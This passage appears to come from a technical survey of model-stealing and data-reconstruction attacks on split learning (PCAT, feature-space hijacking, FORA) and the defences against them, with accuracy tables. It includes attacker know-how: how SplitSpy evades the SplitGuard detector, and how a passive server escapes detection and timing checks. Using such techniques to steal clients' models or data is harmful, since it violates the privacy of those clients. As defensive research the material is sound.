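| σ | Original network (%) | PCAT (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Image error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.28 | 74.52 | 5.76 | 0.0362 |
| 0.1 | 79.80 | 77.79 | 2.01 | 0.0864 |
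| 0.3 | 79.90 | 79.00 | 0.90 | 0.2108 |
| 0.5 | 80.07 | 79.45 | 0.62 | 0.3690 |

The image error increased tenfold. Gao and Zhang don't give the pixel scale, but if pixels run from 0 to 1, even a plain grey image has an error of at most 0.25, so the reconstructions at the highest noise level would have been worthless. The client lost almost no accuracy with this protection, but the thief's network still came within 0.62 points of the original.

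Gao and Zhang were surprised by this result and attribute it to noise slowing the original network's convergence, which gives the substitute time to catch up. This would fit their finding that a substitute learns more from a server model that changes as it trains than from a finished one.

The noise may also make the server model more tolerant. Suppose the client model turns a cat into the number 5 and the noise moves it to anywhere between 4 and 6. The server model then has to learn that all of these values mean "cat". If a substitute turns a cat into 4.3, the server model now classifies it correctly, whereas one trained only on values close to 5 might not. Gao and Zhang didn't test this. One way would be to add the noise only after the original network had converged, when it could no longer slow its training.

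Differential privacy, in its basic form, adds enough noise to guarantee that changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7.

In Gao and Zhang's test, the client added Laplacian noise, which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise, to the gradients it received from the server. This was meant to protect the client model and, through it, the next intermediate outputs. The server had five private images per class for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10. Gao and Zhang label the strength of the defence σ, but smaller values mean more noise and infinity means none.

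| Dataset | σ | Original network (%) | PCAT (%) | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ∞ | 99.00 | 97.31 | 1.69 |
| MNIST | 70 | 94.10 | 91.12 | 2.98 |
| MNIST | 60 | 90.79 | 88.66 | 2.13 |
| MNIST | 50 | 84.71 | 80.84 | 3.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | ∞ | 93.20 | 86.50 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 85.18 | 77.45 | 7.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 80.17 | 71.14 | 9.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 73.17 | 68.34 | 4.83 |

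The stolen network again gets worse along with the original. With the most noise, the client's network lost 14 points on MNIST while the gap between the two widened by about 2, and on CIFAR-10 it lost 20 points while the gap shrank. The privacy guarantee also seems weak. If σ plays the role of ε, as the lower noise at larger σ suggests, then σ = 50 allows probabilities to change by a factor of up to e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is practically no restriction.

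Zhu and colleagues argue that differential privacy cannot work for the intermediate outputs, because it would require them to stay almost the same whatever image the client put in, making them useless for classification. This is true if each image gets a strong guarantee. The classifier can still work with weaker noise, as the Gaussian tests show, but the noise in those tests had no formal guarantee and didn't protect the model.

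### Defences designed for PCAT

These measures all change what the server can learn from individual messages, but PCAT needs a trained server model and labelled examples. A defence would have to keep the server from having one or the other, or make the two less useful together. The client cannot control which examples the server collects elsewhere, and a two-part network only works if the server model learns to classify the client's outputs. Hiding the labels in a U-shaped network helps when the server has few examples, but much less when it has more.

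The journal version of PCAT, *Functionality and Data Stealing by Pseudo-Client Attack and Target Defenses* (2024), proposes new defences against the attack and then improves the attack to counter them. A client would therefore be unwise to rely on such a defence if it has been tested only against the original PCAT.

### Encryption and secret sharing

Cryptography can prevent the server from reading the server model. Erdoğan and colleagues consider measures such as homomorphic encryption necessary for provable security. It lets the server compute with numbers it cannot read. For example, the server can add an encrypted 2 to an encrypted 3 and return a result that the client decrypts as 5.

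If the whole exchange runs on encrypted data, the server cannot read the intermediate outputs or the gradients, though it still sees their format and how many batches the client sends. PCAT trains a substitute against the server's own model, so the server must be able to read that model's trained parameters. If it updates them with encrypted gradients, they become encrypted too, and the server has no usable model for the attack. A scheme that encrypts only the intermediate outputs and keeps the server's parameters readable still leaves the server with the model that PCAT exploits.

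Zhu and colleagues think homomorphic encryption is hardly practical for deep networks. The usual schemes support only addition and multiplication, so the server has to approximate functions such as ReLU, and the forward and backward passes become extremely slow. In one earlier scheme, the server held only one layer, which left the client to do nearly all the computing.

Khan, Budzys and Michalas (2025), in *Split Happens*, use function secret sharing instead, which is faster but needs two servers that don't collude. It splits a function into two shares that reveal nothing separately and add up to the original. For instance, 3x is the sum of 10x and −7x, and someone who sees only 10x cannot tell what the total is. They apply it to a U-shaped network in four steps:

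1. The client computes its intermediate outputs Z, adds a large random mask and sends the masked numbers to both servers.
2. Each server applies its share of the server's layers to the masked numbers.
3. The client combines the two results, runs them through its own last layer and computes the loss with its secret labels.
4. The client sends back what the servers need for the gradients in hidden form, and each server updates its share.

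Each server sees masked intermediate outputs, masked gradients and one share of the function. Khan and colleagues conclude that PCAT and FORA must fail because the server never receives the real intermediate outputs. This is a reasonable argument against FORA, which imitates those outputs, but it doesn't apply to PCAT's theft of the model, which doesn't use them.

Their design may stop PCAT for another reason. They state that neither the model nor the gradients are readable during training, so a single server would have no complete server model to attach a substitute to. They didn't run the attack to check. The protection would also have to continue after training, because a company that later received both shares could put the server model together and run the simpler version of PCAT, which starts from a finished model.

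The next table compares the protected network with an ordinary U-shaped one. Both have two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and both were trained for ten epochs on a desktop computer.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, protected (%) | Training time, ordinary (minutes) | Training time, protected (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.30 | 97.21 | 1.4 | 171 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.65 | 79.23 | 1.5 | 362 |
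| CIFAR | 65.79 | 45.78 | 1.2 | 570 |

Training took over 100 times as long on MNIST and almost 500 times as long on CIFAR. The parties exchanged about twice as much data for MNIST and four times as much for CIFAR. Accuracy on CIFAR fell by 20 points, which is more than the small drop Khan and colleagues describe. Secret sharing doesn't seem to be the only cause of this loss. AriaNN, an older system that applies it to the entire network, reached 65.57% on the same task, although it took 2,234 minutes.

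### Why detectors miss passive attackers

A client might prefer to train normally and stop as soon as it notices an attack. This can work against feature-space hijacking because the attacker has to send false gradients. As Semenov and colleagues describe the attack, the server trains an encoder that turns its own images into numbers and a decoder that reverses this. It also trains a discriminator to tell the encoder's outputs from the client's. It then returns gradients that push the client model to produce outputs like the encoder's, which the decoder can turn back into images.

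The hijacker's gradients depend on the discriminator and not on the client's labels. SplitGuard, a detector by the UnSplit team, exploits this. The client occasionally sends a batch with deliberately wrong labels and compares the gradients it gets back with those for normal batches. An honest server's gradients should look different, because the wrong labels pull the network away from what it has learned, whereas a hijacker's look much the same. The client computes a score from the comparison and can halt the training.

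Attackers have adapted to this test with an attack called SplitSpy, in which the server looks for examples whose labels differ strongly from its own predictions, treats them as the client's fakes and leaves them out of the hijacking. Semenov and colleagues consider SplitSpy weaker than the original attack when the client isn't using SplitGuard, so the detector still makes the attacker's task harder.

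A passive attacker passes such tests without any adaptation. A PCAT server returns the correct gradient whether the labels are right or wrong. Since the client's messages are the same with and without the attack, for any detector that examines them,

P(alarm | passive attack) = P(alarm | no attack).

A detector that raises a false alarm in 1% of honest training runs would also raise an alarm in 1% of runs attacked with PCAT, UnSplit, SDAR or FORA. Making it more sensitive would increase the false-alarm rate and the detection rate equally.

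Measuring delays wouldn't reliably help either. PCAT and SDAR add a fraction of a second to each training step, which a client might notice on a fast and steady connection. But the server could save the messages and each version of its own model, answer the client at normal speed and train the substitute later.
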